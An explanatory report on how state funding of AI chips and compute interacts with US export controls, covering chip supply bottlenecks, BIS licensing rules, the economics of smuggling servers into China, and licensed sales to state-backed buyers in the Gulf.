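# State-backed investment in compute and chips, and its effect on competition and export controls

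## How advanced chips are made, sold and controlled

Advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200 and B300 and Huawei's Ascend series, are processors designed to train and run artificial intelligence models. Compute is the processing capacity these chips supply, whether the user owns or rents them. Governments treat both as strategic goods and spend public money on chip factories, chips for state bodies and shares in chipmakers. Some also restrict trade through export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before supplying certain goods, software or technology to certain destinations or buyers, or for certain uses.

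China's state spending on chips began before US export controls tightened. In 2014 the Chinese government adopted a policy of building a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, according to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a study by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. The United States began tightening its controls on chip exports to China in 2018 and extended them to advanced AI chips in general in October 2022. Both policies have since expanded, and they conflict when one government pays for something that another is trying to withhold.

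### From a design to a data centre

To make an Nvidia chip, engineers first design it with specialised software from a few suppliers such as Cadence and Synopsys. Nvidia dominates the design step. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the top five designers had delivered a total of some 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Around half were Nvidia's, and these supplied more than 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google and Amazon design chips mostly for their own data centres, AMD sells its chips to other companies, and Huawei supplied roughly 6% of the chips in 2025.

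Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. For nearly all AI chips, that foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Epoch AI estimated that TSMC does about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication. Machines print a pattern on a silicon wafer, etch it and deposit new material, layer by layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the other equipment.

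An AI chip carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory right beside the processor, because the processor would otherwise be idle most of the time for lack of data. HBM is the chip's most expensive component. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. They ship the stacks to TSMC, which mounts them and the processor together on a shared base with very dense wiring. TSMC calls this packaging method CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

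Manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro then build the finished chips into servers, often eight to a machine, or into cabinets that hold 72. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so the chips in a 72-chip cabinet need about 72 kilowatts, excluding power for cooling. The largest customers are the "hyperscalers", large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre sales in the quarter to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

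### Why supply lags behind money

Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of CoWoS packaging and of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value in 2025. They used only about 12% of advanced processor wafers, because phones and other products use the same factories. Packaging and memory therefore looked like the bottlenecks. Epoch inferred chip volumes largely from companies' revenue, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap between 90% and 12% is wide enough to allow for large errors.

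TSMC's packaging capacity rose at least fourfold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to industry estimates that Epoch used. But Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that the company's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still called that capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026.

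Investment in new factories takes years to produce chips. TSMC has budgeted $60–64 billion for capital spending in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026) reports that TSMC has finished building its second plant in Arizona but expects production there only from the third quarter of 2027, and that an additional plant in Tainan should follow in the first half of 2028.

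Buyers have already claimed much of what existing plants will make. SK hynix told investors in October 2026 that its memory was "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). That includes orders still under discussion; signed long-term contracts cover a little over half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*, reported that Samsung had sold its entire 2027 output of HBM and that customers kept asking for more. Memory makers have an interest in talking up scarcity, but SK hynix (2026) also reported an operating margin of 80%, which is hard to earn without a real shortage. By late October 2026, Nvidia had committed $390 billion to its suppliers, up from $119 billion six months earlier, mostly because of multi-year memory contracts.

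According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, partly because each generation of chip is more powerful. But a buyer with a large budget cannot increase output much within a year. Over a year or two, extra money mostly affects who gets the chips, though over five years it can add factories.

### The ways a state puts money in

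The simplest form of state support is a grant, which the recipient does not have to repay. Tax relief has a similar effect. For example, a government may let a company subtract part of the cost of a new factory from its tax bill. This does little for a firm with no profits to tax, unless the state pays out the unused relief in cash.

Subsidies are harder to see when they come as cheap loans. Suppose a chipmaker borrows $10 billion from a state bank at 2% interest when a private bank would charge 6%. It saves $400 million in the first year, as much as it would gain from a grant of that size, but the saving may not appear as a subsidy in any budget. Share purchases raise the same difficulty. China's National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, has bought stakes in chip companies in three phases since 2014. A state that pays the market price and seeks a market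 return is investing as a private investor would, but one that accepts terms a private investor would refuse is providing below-market financing. Outsiders rarely know enough about the terms to be sure which is happening.

A state can also influence demand. It may buy chips or compute directly for a ministry, university or national computing centre, or it may issue a procurement mandate, a rule on which products state bodies or subsidised projects must or must not buy. A mandate brings the favoured supplier customers and costs the treasury little at first, because the buyers bear the cost of taking a product they would not otherwise have chosen.

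During a chip shortage, governments can increase supply some years later by funding factories, whereas if they fund chip purchases, they have to wait behind buyers who have already booked the existing supply.

"State-backed buyer" is a loose label for customers that receive government support. A state-owned buyer belongs to a government, perhaps through a sovereign wealth fund (a state's investment fund) such as Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. A state-funded buyer, such as an independent research laboratory that relies on government grants, is not owned by the government but buys its chips largely with public money. A subsidized private company still spends mainly its own money and answers to its own shareholders, and a tax break or cheap electricity may change its plans only slightly.

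These differences also affect who needs an export licence. When BIS, the US export-control agency, eased its rules for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in July 2026, it exempted the country's government agencies from the licence requirement for advanced chips. It kept the requirement for state-owned corporations and for the agencies' contractors and grantees, unless BIS approves them by name, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026).

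### How a US export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the US export controls on chips. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on what the product is, where it is going and who will use it.

BIS lists the products it controls on the Commerce Control List. For AI chips the main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP), which the National Law Review (2026) describes in a form that comes to this:

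TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (length in bits of the numbers involved)

The factor of 2 is there because a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,832. Dividing by 8 gives its speed on 8-bit numbers, about 1,979 trillion operations a second. The later B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, or roughly 2.3 H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e is the number of H100s with the same 8-bit speed.

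Chip designers adapt their products to export limits. After the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the A100 and H100 in October 2022, Nvidia slowed the link between chips to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. A year later, BIS restricted those chips as well by setting limits on total processing performance and performance density (processing performance relative to the chip's area). Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay below the new limits.

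The next factor is the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, including Group A:5 for close partners and Group D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. The group helps determine whether a seller needs a licence, and BIS sets a review policy for the applications it receives. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS almost always refuses; the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) cites lawyers who regard this policy as effectively a ban. Under case-by-case review, the seller has a real chance of approval, usually with conditions.

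Controls also depend on the buyer. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that it considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy, and sellers need a licence to supply them with controlled goods and some others. Sellers of advanced chips also need a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or parent in China, wherever the chips are going (Mondaq, 2025). Because the Entity List names specific organisations, state investors can sometimes get round it without smuggling, by buying a business from a listed company. In November 2020 Huawei, which was on the list, sold its Honor business to a consortium of Chinese state bodies. BIS did not list Honor, and according to the Congressional Research Service the business was then free to deal with American suppliers again.

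These controls would achieve little if they covered only goods shipped from the United States, since TSMC makes nearly all of these chips, mainly in Taiwan. BIS therefore claims authority over foreign-made goods too. A foreign product falls under US rules if it contains more than a small share of American content. Under the foreign direct product rule, it can also fall under them if it was made with American technology, software or equipment, even if it contains no American parts. BIS widened that rule in 2020 to stop foreign foundries from making chips for Huawei. The version of the rule for advanced computing applies to shipments to any country, and BIS kept that worldwide scope in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

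Controls on chips limit what a country can buy now, while controls on chipmaking tools limit what its own factories can make in later years. BIS described its October 2022 and October 2023 rules as an effort to impose both limits on China. Chips wear out and become outdated, so buyers have to keep replacing them. A lithography machine that arrived before a control took effect keeps printing wafers, so buyers benefit from stockpiling tools ahead of a new rule. Tool controls also need allies' cooperation. ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese, so Washington had to negotiate with both governments.

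Memory falls between chips and chipmaking tools, because a Chinese chip designer might want to import it as a component for its own processors. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024 and extended the agency's reach over foreign-made tools. A state that pays for foreign chips therefore faces the chip controls, while one that pays for factories at home faces the controls on tools and often those on memory as well.

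The rules have changed direction several times:

| Date | What changed | Account |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts advanced AI chips and the tools to make them for China | Congressional Research Service |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the limits and catches the A800 and H800 | Congressional Research Service |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets licensing for the whole world in three tiers of countries; BIS never enforces it | Mondaq |
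| April–August 2025 | BIS requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, then approves sales to China | Epoch AI; Congressional Research Service |
| January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 for China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review | Congressional Research Service |
| July 2026 | BIS moves the UAE into Group A:5 and exempts approved buyers there | Mondaq |
| November 2026 | BIS requires licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | Morrison Foerster |

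Since September 2026, US agencies have written "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". When BIS (2026) announced the November rule as one about "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", it meant the same AI chips as before.

According to Epoch AI's database of chip imports, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes for itself. State money could shift those shares legally, as when a government-owned company in the Gulf buys chips under licence. It could also weaken export controls if subsidised Chinese factories learned to make good enough substitutes for foreign chips. An assessment of each use of public money therefore has to establish both whether it changes who gets advanced chips and whether it defeats the controls.

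## When extra money gets round an export control, and when it does not

Whether a state's money increases the total supply of chips or only takes them from other buyers depends on how much manufacturers can raise output before the state-backed buyer needs delivery.

### When output is fixed

Suppose that factories can deliver 100 AI servers this quarter and no more, whatever anyone offers. Three imaginary buyers want 140 between them:

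| Buyer | Servers wanted | Highest price it will pay | Servers it gets | Servers it gets if South has a subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 60 | $600,000 | 60 | 60 |
| East | 40 | $550,000 | 40 | 0 |
| South | 40 | $500,000 | 0 | 40 |

At first the price settles just above $500,000, where South stops bidding. South's government then offers to add up to $150,000 per server. South can now outbid everyone, so it takes 40 servers, and the price climbs until East stops bidding, just above $550,000. The factories still deliver 100 servers, and the sellers earn about $5 million more. North pays $3 million of that for the same 60 servers as before. South's government spends only about $2 million, because $50,000 per server was enough to outbid East.

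Real chip sales are less like an auction. TSMC's C.C. Wei told investors in 2026 that the company does not play favourites among customers while capacity is tight, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*. Money still helps at the margin. Customers who want more than their original allocation may have to pay a premium, which could raise some costs by as much as 25%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

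Price matters more in the resale market. Stan (2026) reported in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that sellers had put thousands of Nvidia B300s up for sale in November 2026, after the US rule on remote access. Those chips already existed, so the sales changed who held them without adding to the total supply.

Making a weaker chip for a controlled market can also reduce the supply of stronger ones. In 2025 Nvidia was reportedly planning the B30A for China, a version of the B300 with one processor die instead of two and half the memory. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, points out in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) that both chips need the same scarce memory, wafers and packaging. If those inputs are short, each B30A sold to a Chinese buyer uses supplies that would have gone into a B300 for someone else.

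### When output can grow

Now suppose the factories have time to expand and can make extra servers for $520,000 each. South would not pay that much on its own, but it will with the same kind of subsidy, here $20,000 a server. The factories make 40 more servers, raising output from 100 to 140. East keeps its servers, and nobody pays more than $520,000.

Most markets lie between these two cases, and economists disagree about where. Goolsbee (1997), in *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods*, found that a 10% tax credit for buying equipment raised equipment prices by 3.5–7%, so suppliers captured between a third and two-thirds of the benefit. The effect lasted several years and was largest for goods with long order backlogs or little import competition. Whelan (1999), in *Tax Incentives, Material Inputs, and the Supply Curve for Capital Equipment*, replied that the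 tax changes had coincided with shocks to equipment makers' own costs, and that the link to prices disappeared after adjusting for those costs. The dispute concerns machinery in general, but AI chips have long backlogs and few alternatives, the conditions under which Goolsbee found the strongest effect, so a subsidy for buying them in 2026 probably goes largely into higher prices.

How quickly extra money produces extra chips depends on the stage of production. Packaging can grow fairly fast. Industry estimates put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC can also convert some older production lines to newer processes. A new factory takes much longer. Wei put construction at two to three years and the time to reach full output at another one to two, according to SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site.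 A factory that a government agreed to fund in December 2026 would therefore reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031. The builder also has to wait for chipmaking equipment, which used to arrive in three to six months and can now take as long as eight. TSMC reportedly stopped negotiating equipment prices in 2026 to get its tools on time.

### Controls that raise a cost and controls that remove an input

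Some export controls only make an input more expensive. The buyer can still get it from smugglers, who charge for the risk they take, or use several weaker chips in place of a stronger one, and a subsidy can cover the extra cost. Other controls cut off the input entirely, because nobody will supply it at any price a state would pay. Money then helps only by funding a replacement, which takes years to develop.

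Export controls on AI chips mostly raise buyers' costs rather than block access. Many companies around the world own these chips, a server is small enough to resell, and buyers can link weaker chips into larger clusters.

Extra money can get round a control on high-bandwidth memory only for a while. The three main makers are all in the United States or South Korea, so a rule can cut off most new supply, but memory stacks are small enough for a buyer to store. According to IFP, every Huawei AI chip that analysts had taken apart by October 2025 contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK hynix, which Huawei had acquired before the rules tightened. Huawei had reportedly obtained 2.9 million of those dies from TSMC illicitly. Buying early let Huawei get round the control, but its stock shrinks with every chip it ships. Once the stock runs out, Huawei will be limited to what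 Chinese factories can make. IFP cited a projection that CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, would produce 2.2 million stacks in 2026, up from 40,000 in 2025. At eight stacks a chip, that is enough for 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

Extra money helps least with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, because their only maker, ASML, may not sell them to China. It can partly get round the controls on the next best technology, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography. Chinese firms had no share of that market in October 2025, though some were reportedly testing a prototype. ASML sold its first commercial immersion machine in 2003, and TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips with such machines only in 2018, so even a working Chinese prototype might be many years from producing chips that advanced. But IFP also noted that in October 2025 most Chinese buyers could still import some older DUV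 immersion models that are good enough for 7-nanometre chips. The obstacle to buying those machines was their price, which state funding can cover.

These older tools are the hardest case to classify. A factory without extreme ultraviolet machines can still make advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes more machine time and spoils more chips. IFP cited estimates that only 5–20% of Huawei's Ascend chips worked, compared with a likely 60–80% for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300. At 12.5%, the middle of the Huawei range, a factory has to start 4.8 times as many chips for each working one as it would at 60%. Chinese yields may have improved since those estimates.

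A state can pay for the spoiled wafers, so for a small batch of chips the control on tools only raises the cost. At larger volumes, machine time limits output. A factory that would make 48,000 good chips a month at the higher yield makes 10,000 at the lower one, whatever the subsidy. It can make more only if it gets more machines or its engineers raise the yield with practice.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has suggested that Chinese companies could also get round the controls by running more chips of lower efficiency, because China has abundant energy, according to Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China*. On cost this is plausible. IFP found that Huawei's largest system, the CloudMatrix 384, needed 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's best Blackwell servers to do the same work, and it put energy at about 10% of the cost of a B300 cluster. The extra energy would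 then add about 15% to the total bill, which a subsidy could easily cover. But electricity was not the scarce input, and the argument assumes that enough of the less efficient chips are available, which depends on Chinese yields and memory.

Export controls also have economic costs for the country that imposes them, and partial controls may cost it more than they gain. In the economic model in *Sabotage as Industrial Policy*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, partly disrupting foreign chip production lowers real income in the United States, while disrupting it completely raises real income by shifting production and improving the terms of trade. This result covers only income, and a government might accept the loss to slow a rival's military or AI development.

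### What a reseller needs to earn

For chips, the cost that a control adds is mostly the price of someone else's risk. A reseller buys a server on the open market and sells it in the controlled country, and the deal pays on average if

(1 − q) × (C − W − t) > q × (W + F)

Here W is the open-market price, C the price in the controlled country, t the cost of moving the server, q the chance of losing it and F the penalty if that happens. The left side is the profit from a successful delivery times the chance of success, and the right side is the loss from a failed delivery times the chance of failure.

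In April 2026 a server with eight B300s cost about $550,000 in the United States and about 7 million yuan ($1 million) in China, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Suppose transport (t) costs $50,000, so that a successful delivery earns $400,000. This figure for t is illustrative, as are the values of q and F below. With no penalty, the trade is profitable on average if the chance of loss is below 42%. With a penalty equal to the server's US price, the chance of loss must be below 27%. These thresholds assume that the reseller pays for transport only on delivery. If the reseller pays in advance, the first threshold falls to 40%.

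Rearranging the condition gives the lowest price in the controlled country at which the trade still pays. With the same W and t, and a penalty of $550,000:

| Chance of losing the server | Lowest price at which the trade pays |
|---|---|
| 25% | $0.97 million |
| 50% | $1.7 million |
| 75% | $3.9 million |
| 90% | $10.5 million |

Better enforcement raises the price that resellers need, slowly at first and then very steeply. A subsidy to Chinese buyers counteracts this by letting them pay a higher C, which keeps resellers in business at odds that would otherwise drive them out. But if nearly every server is lost on the way, few states would pay the price needed, and the control in effect removes the input instead of only raising its cost.

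Customs seizure is only one of the risks in this trade. *倒卖B300* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志, followed a middleman who went to Shenzhen to find B300 servers and had closed no deals after two months. One evening he joined 40 or 50 people outside a hotel where an owner of servers was supposedly staying, and everyone he asked was another middleman. Most participants earned nothing because of fraud, broken agreements and legal trouble. Middlemen are still useful to the owner, because each one shields the owner from informers and fake customers. In terms of the condition, the owner accepts a higher t in return for a lower q.

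The penalty is just as hard to quantify, because it may include prison. In March 2026 US authorities prosecuted a co-founder of Supermicro, an Nvidia partner, and Reuters's sources attributed the scarcity of servers in China to that case. Nvidia also refuses to service diverted systems, which makes them worth less to the buyer and so lowers C slightly.

The gap between the two prices has since widened. By late November 2026 traders in China were quoting about $3 million a server, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*, though nobody had verified the listings. If buyers pay that much, the break-even chance of loss rises to 81% with no penalty and 69% with a $550,000 penalty. Smugglers may not face such odds, since the price may instead reflect many buyers competing for few servers.

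### What the premium costs a state

At the April prices, 1,000 smuggled servers cost about $450 million more than they would in the United States. That premium is a little under 1% of the registered capital of the third phase of China's Big Fund, which the government set up in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) (Zhang, 2024, *China Sets Up Largest of Three Chip-Focused Big Funds With USD47.5 Billion*). The fund does not pay for smuggled servers, so the comparison shows only that the Chinese state could afford the premium on a few thousand servers.

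Legal sales of a weaker chip would need a much smaller subsidy. IFP estimated that a cluster of B30As would cost about 20% more than a B300 cluster with the same processing speed and memory bandwidth, and argued that state subsidies "could easily" cover the difference. The B30A was expected to have half the performance of the B300 at about half the price, so a buyer would need twice as many. IFP assumed that this would multiply the cost of servers by 1.1, of networking by 2 and of energy by 0.8. In a typical cluster these make up 71%, 19% and 10% of the cost, which gives:

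0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 ≈ 1.24

For a cluster that would cost $1 billion with B300s, the subsidy would be about $240 million, mostly for extra networking. IFP, which opposed the sale, based this estimate on press reports of the chip's specifications and the prices of older servers. Even so, the extra cost would have to be several times larger to deter a state that wanted the compute.

A lower performance limit does add that much cost. Nvidia's earlier chip for China, the H20, has less than a twelfth of the B30A's processing speed, and an eight-chip H20 server cost around $150,000 in early 2025. Matching one B300 server, which IFP priced at $530,000, would take at least 24 H20 servers, or $3.6 million before any extra networking. The gap is narrower for running finished models, which depends more on memory speed, where the H20 is relatively strong.

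One objection is that money spent on a premium cannot be spent on anything else. The objection is especially strong for smuggled chips, because Nvidia and TSMC receive no more than the open-market price. The premium goes to resellers and middlemen, so it does not fund new production lines in China or anywhere else. If the same $450 million were invested in a Chinese chip factory, the factory might still be producing chips ten years later.

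Some of the benefit of factory subsidies also goes abroad, however. Miao, in *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions*, modelled the foundry industry and found that the best subsidy is small when the risk of trade disruption is low, because one country pays and customers worldwide benefit. Export controls are themselves a disruption, so China faces a high risk and has a stronger case for spending on factories. But paying the premium is faster, which matters to a laboratory that needs to train a model in 2027 and cannot wait for a factory that will open in 2029.

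A state's budget also has practical limits. According to Fortune (2024), the Ministry of Finance is the largest shareholder in the Big Fund's third phase, and most of the other investors are state-owned banks and investment firms linked to local governments. These investors provided 138.7 billion yuan for the first phase and 204.1 billion for the second, with mixed results, including notable failures and corruption scandals. Funding for buyers of smuggled servers would be harder to supervise, and many Chinese technology companies already avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of US sanctions.

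Extra money also raises the price. When few servers are getting through, subsidizing every Chinese buyer mostly increases what they pay suppliers, as in the example with fixed output. At the quotes of late November 2026, the premium on 1,000 servers would be about $2.45 billion, over five times the April figure. At that rate, the entire third phase of the Big Fund would cover the premium on about 19,000 servers, or 155,000 chips. That is roughly 2% of the 6.9 million B300-equivalents that IFP expected US companies to produce in 2026.

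## State-backed buyers with licences: the Gulf

Chinese buyers pay smugglers a premium because they cannot get a licence for the chips they want, whereas buyers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar can. The United States used to prohibit large exports of AI processors to the Gulf, for fear that the chips would end up in China. Since 2025 it has approved sales of several hundred thousand, many of them to companies owned by Gulf governments or controlled by members of a ruling family.

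### From the fund to the tenants

In Saudi Arabia and Qatar, a sovereign wealth fund finances a state-owned company to buy chips and build data centres. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund launched Humain in 2025. The Qatar Investment Authority, which holds about $524 billion, launched QAI in December 2025, according to Middle East Eye.

In the UAE, G42 and Core42 buy chips and run data centres, while MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, buys shares in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. G42 is harder to classify than Humain because it is state-backed but not plainly state-owned. Reuters described it as "state-run" in Business Recorder's *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025). But Microsoft has invested $1.5 billion in it, and Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother,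 controls it.

The exporter, usually Nvidia or a server manufacturer, then applies to BIS for a licence to ship the chips. After that, the state company installs them in a data centre and looks for tenants, since no Gulf state has enough AI developers to fill one this large. The biggest project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster inside a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 is building it, OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, and Nvidia will supply the chips, according to Khaleej Times' *How UAE is building AI power through infrastructure, talent* (2026). The partners expected to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

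Humain plans a 500-megawatt data centre for Elon Musk's xAI. In November 2025 it also led a $900 million funding round for Luma AI, a Californian video-generation company. Luma's chief executive told Semafor that the company would start using Saudi compute within weeks, so some of Humain's investment may come back to it as rent. A state that funds its own customers can fill a data centre quickly, but their rent is weak evidence of demand from other customers.

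Opening a data centre sooner is worth more to tenants than cheap electricity, the usual explanation for why they go to the Gulf. Commercial power in Saudi Arabia costs 30–50% less than the global average, according to Middle East Eye. If energy makes up about 10% of the cost of a cluster, as the Institute for Progress estimated for a cluster of Nvidia B300s, that discount saves only 3–5% of the total. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), estimated that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its life. On its model, a company should be willing to pay at least double the US price of power to open a year sooner. The United States and the UAE came top of the paper's ranking of countries.

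### What Washington has approved

In May 2025, the US and the UAE agreed a framework that allowed for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with 20% going to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centres in the UAE. The first licences, in October 2025, did not include G42. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said then that only data centres run by approved American operators would qualify, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*.

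That position lasted about a month. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. These amounts were small compared with the buyers' plans. At up to 1,400 watts a chip, 35,000 GB300s draw about 49 megawatts before cooling, roughly a quarter of the capacity of Stargate UAE's first phase. Humain told Semafor it expected to need 400,000 chips over four years.

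BIS went much further for the UAE in July 2026, when it moved the country from Group D:4 to Group A:5, alongside close US partners. The UAE had been in D:4 because of concerns about missile technology. The most advanced chips formally need a licence for every destination, but BIS enforces that requirement only for certain country groups, including D:4, and for companies with a headquarters or parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The move alone would have ended enforcement in the UAE, so BIS named the UAE in the requirement and exempted a list of buyers, as it explained in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

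The list covers Emirati government agencies, eight US companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and, until 6 April 2027, G42 and Core42. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Other companies must get a licence or ask to join, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on each request. MGX is not on the list, but BIS said it intended to "favorably review" licence applications involving the fund. *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (National Law Review, 2026) corrected press reports that gave the impression that the whole country could now buy chips freely. BIS expected to receive only about 50 fewer licence applications a year across all the goods affected, from drones to chips, because each application can cover a very large shipment.

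G42 and Core42 lose their exemption in April 2027 if they have not become US companies, unless BIS approves them again. BIS did not define what becoming a US company would involve. It could mean moving a headquarters, placing the firm under an American parent or changing the shareholders. Emirati officials have indicated that American investors would own most of G42, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi would more likely try to keep the exempt status than restructure to earn it. Saudi Arabia has no such status, and its company Humain holds a licence that BIS can revoke for a particular product or user.

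Qatar received the largest single approval on 23 November 2026, for 300,000 advanced chips. American companies will use up to 200,000 of them in data centres they own in Qatar, and the rest will go to QAI, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026).

### Do these buyers pay more per chip?

The public figures for the Gulf show no sign that state-backed buyers have bid up prices, as buyers with plenty of money and little patience might, but the figures are too rough to rule it out. The Commerce Department mentioned neither prices nor payment terms when it announced the 2025 approvals.

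Observer reported an estimated value of $1 billion for those approvals. That is about $28,600 a chip if it refers to each company's 35,000 chips, or about $14,300 if it covers both companies. In April 2026 a US server with eight B300s cost about $550,000, or nearly $69,000 a chip. If the estimate is even roughly right, the Gulf buyers are unlikely to have paid a large premium. The gap does not prove that they got a bargain, because the server price includes processors, memory and networking that the estimate may leave out.

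The Commerce Department gave a vaguer value for the Qatari deal, "tens of billions of dollars". At April's server price, 300,000 chips would cost about $20.6 billion, so the value is consistent with an ordinary price for all of them. The Wall Street Journal's wording could also mean that the value covers only QAI's share. QAI would then be paying at least $200,000 a chip, nearly three times the market price, unless the sum includes buildings and power. It is more plausible that the value covers all the chips, but newer chips may cost more than B300s, and nobody has published the contract.

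Prepayment would be a less visible kind of premium. If a buyer paid $2.4 billion for 35,000 chips one year before delivery, a seller that would otherwise have borrowed the money at 6% would save $144 million in interest. Nvidia could use such money because it has large commitments to its own suppliers. It is not known whether any Gulf company has paid early.

The Gulf buyers probably paid ordinary prices, because paying Nvidia more would not have got them a licence. Before 2025 they could afford the chips but could not get them without one. Only the US government could grant a licence, so the Gulf states had to win it over.

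### What they offered instead

The UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over a decade, and under the 2025 framework it is supposed to match its spending on data centres at home with spending on American ones. Saudi Arabia raised its pledge from $600 billion to $1 trillion during the crown prince's visit to Washington in November 2025, when the Commerce Department also approved Humain's chips. The UAE's ambassador welcomed G42's approval in Al Otaiba (2025), *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, and described Emirati investment in US data centres, energy and chip factories as part of the same partnership.

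The UAE made its pledge in May 2025, before American operators in the country received licences in October and G42 received its approval in November. Tom's Hardware reported that later rounds of licences would depend on how the investments progressed. In July 2026 the UAE reaffirmed the matching commitment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). None of this shows how much money had arrived by the time BIS acted.

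A pledge to invest also costs far less than its headline amount, because the investor owns what it buys. Suppose G42 spends $2.4 billion on chips and an Emirati fund puts the same amount into an American data centre. If the data centre earns what the fund would have earned elsewhere, the matching requirement costs nothing. If it earns one percentage point less each year for ten years, the fund gives up about $240 million, equivalent to a 10% premium on the chips. The cost is probably in that range for investments the fund would not otherwise have made, and zero for the rest.

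Many Emirati investments in the United States would probably have been made without diplomatic pressure. BIS put existing Emirati direct investment there at over $1 trillion. In February 2026, MGX co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic, which was already attractive to investors. Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts with the help of $550 million in financing from HSBC, and has leased 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. Core42's projects satisfy Washington, but they also give the company compute in a country where it needs no export licence.

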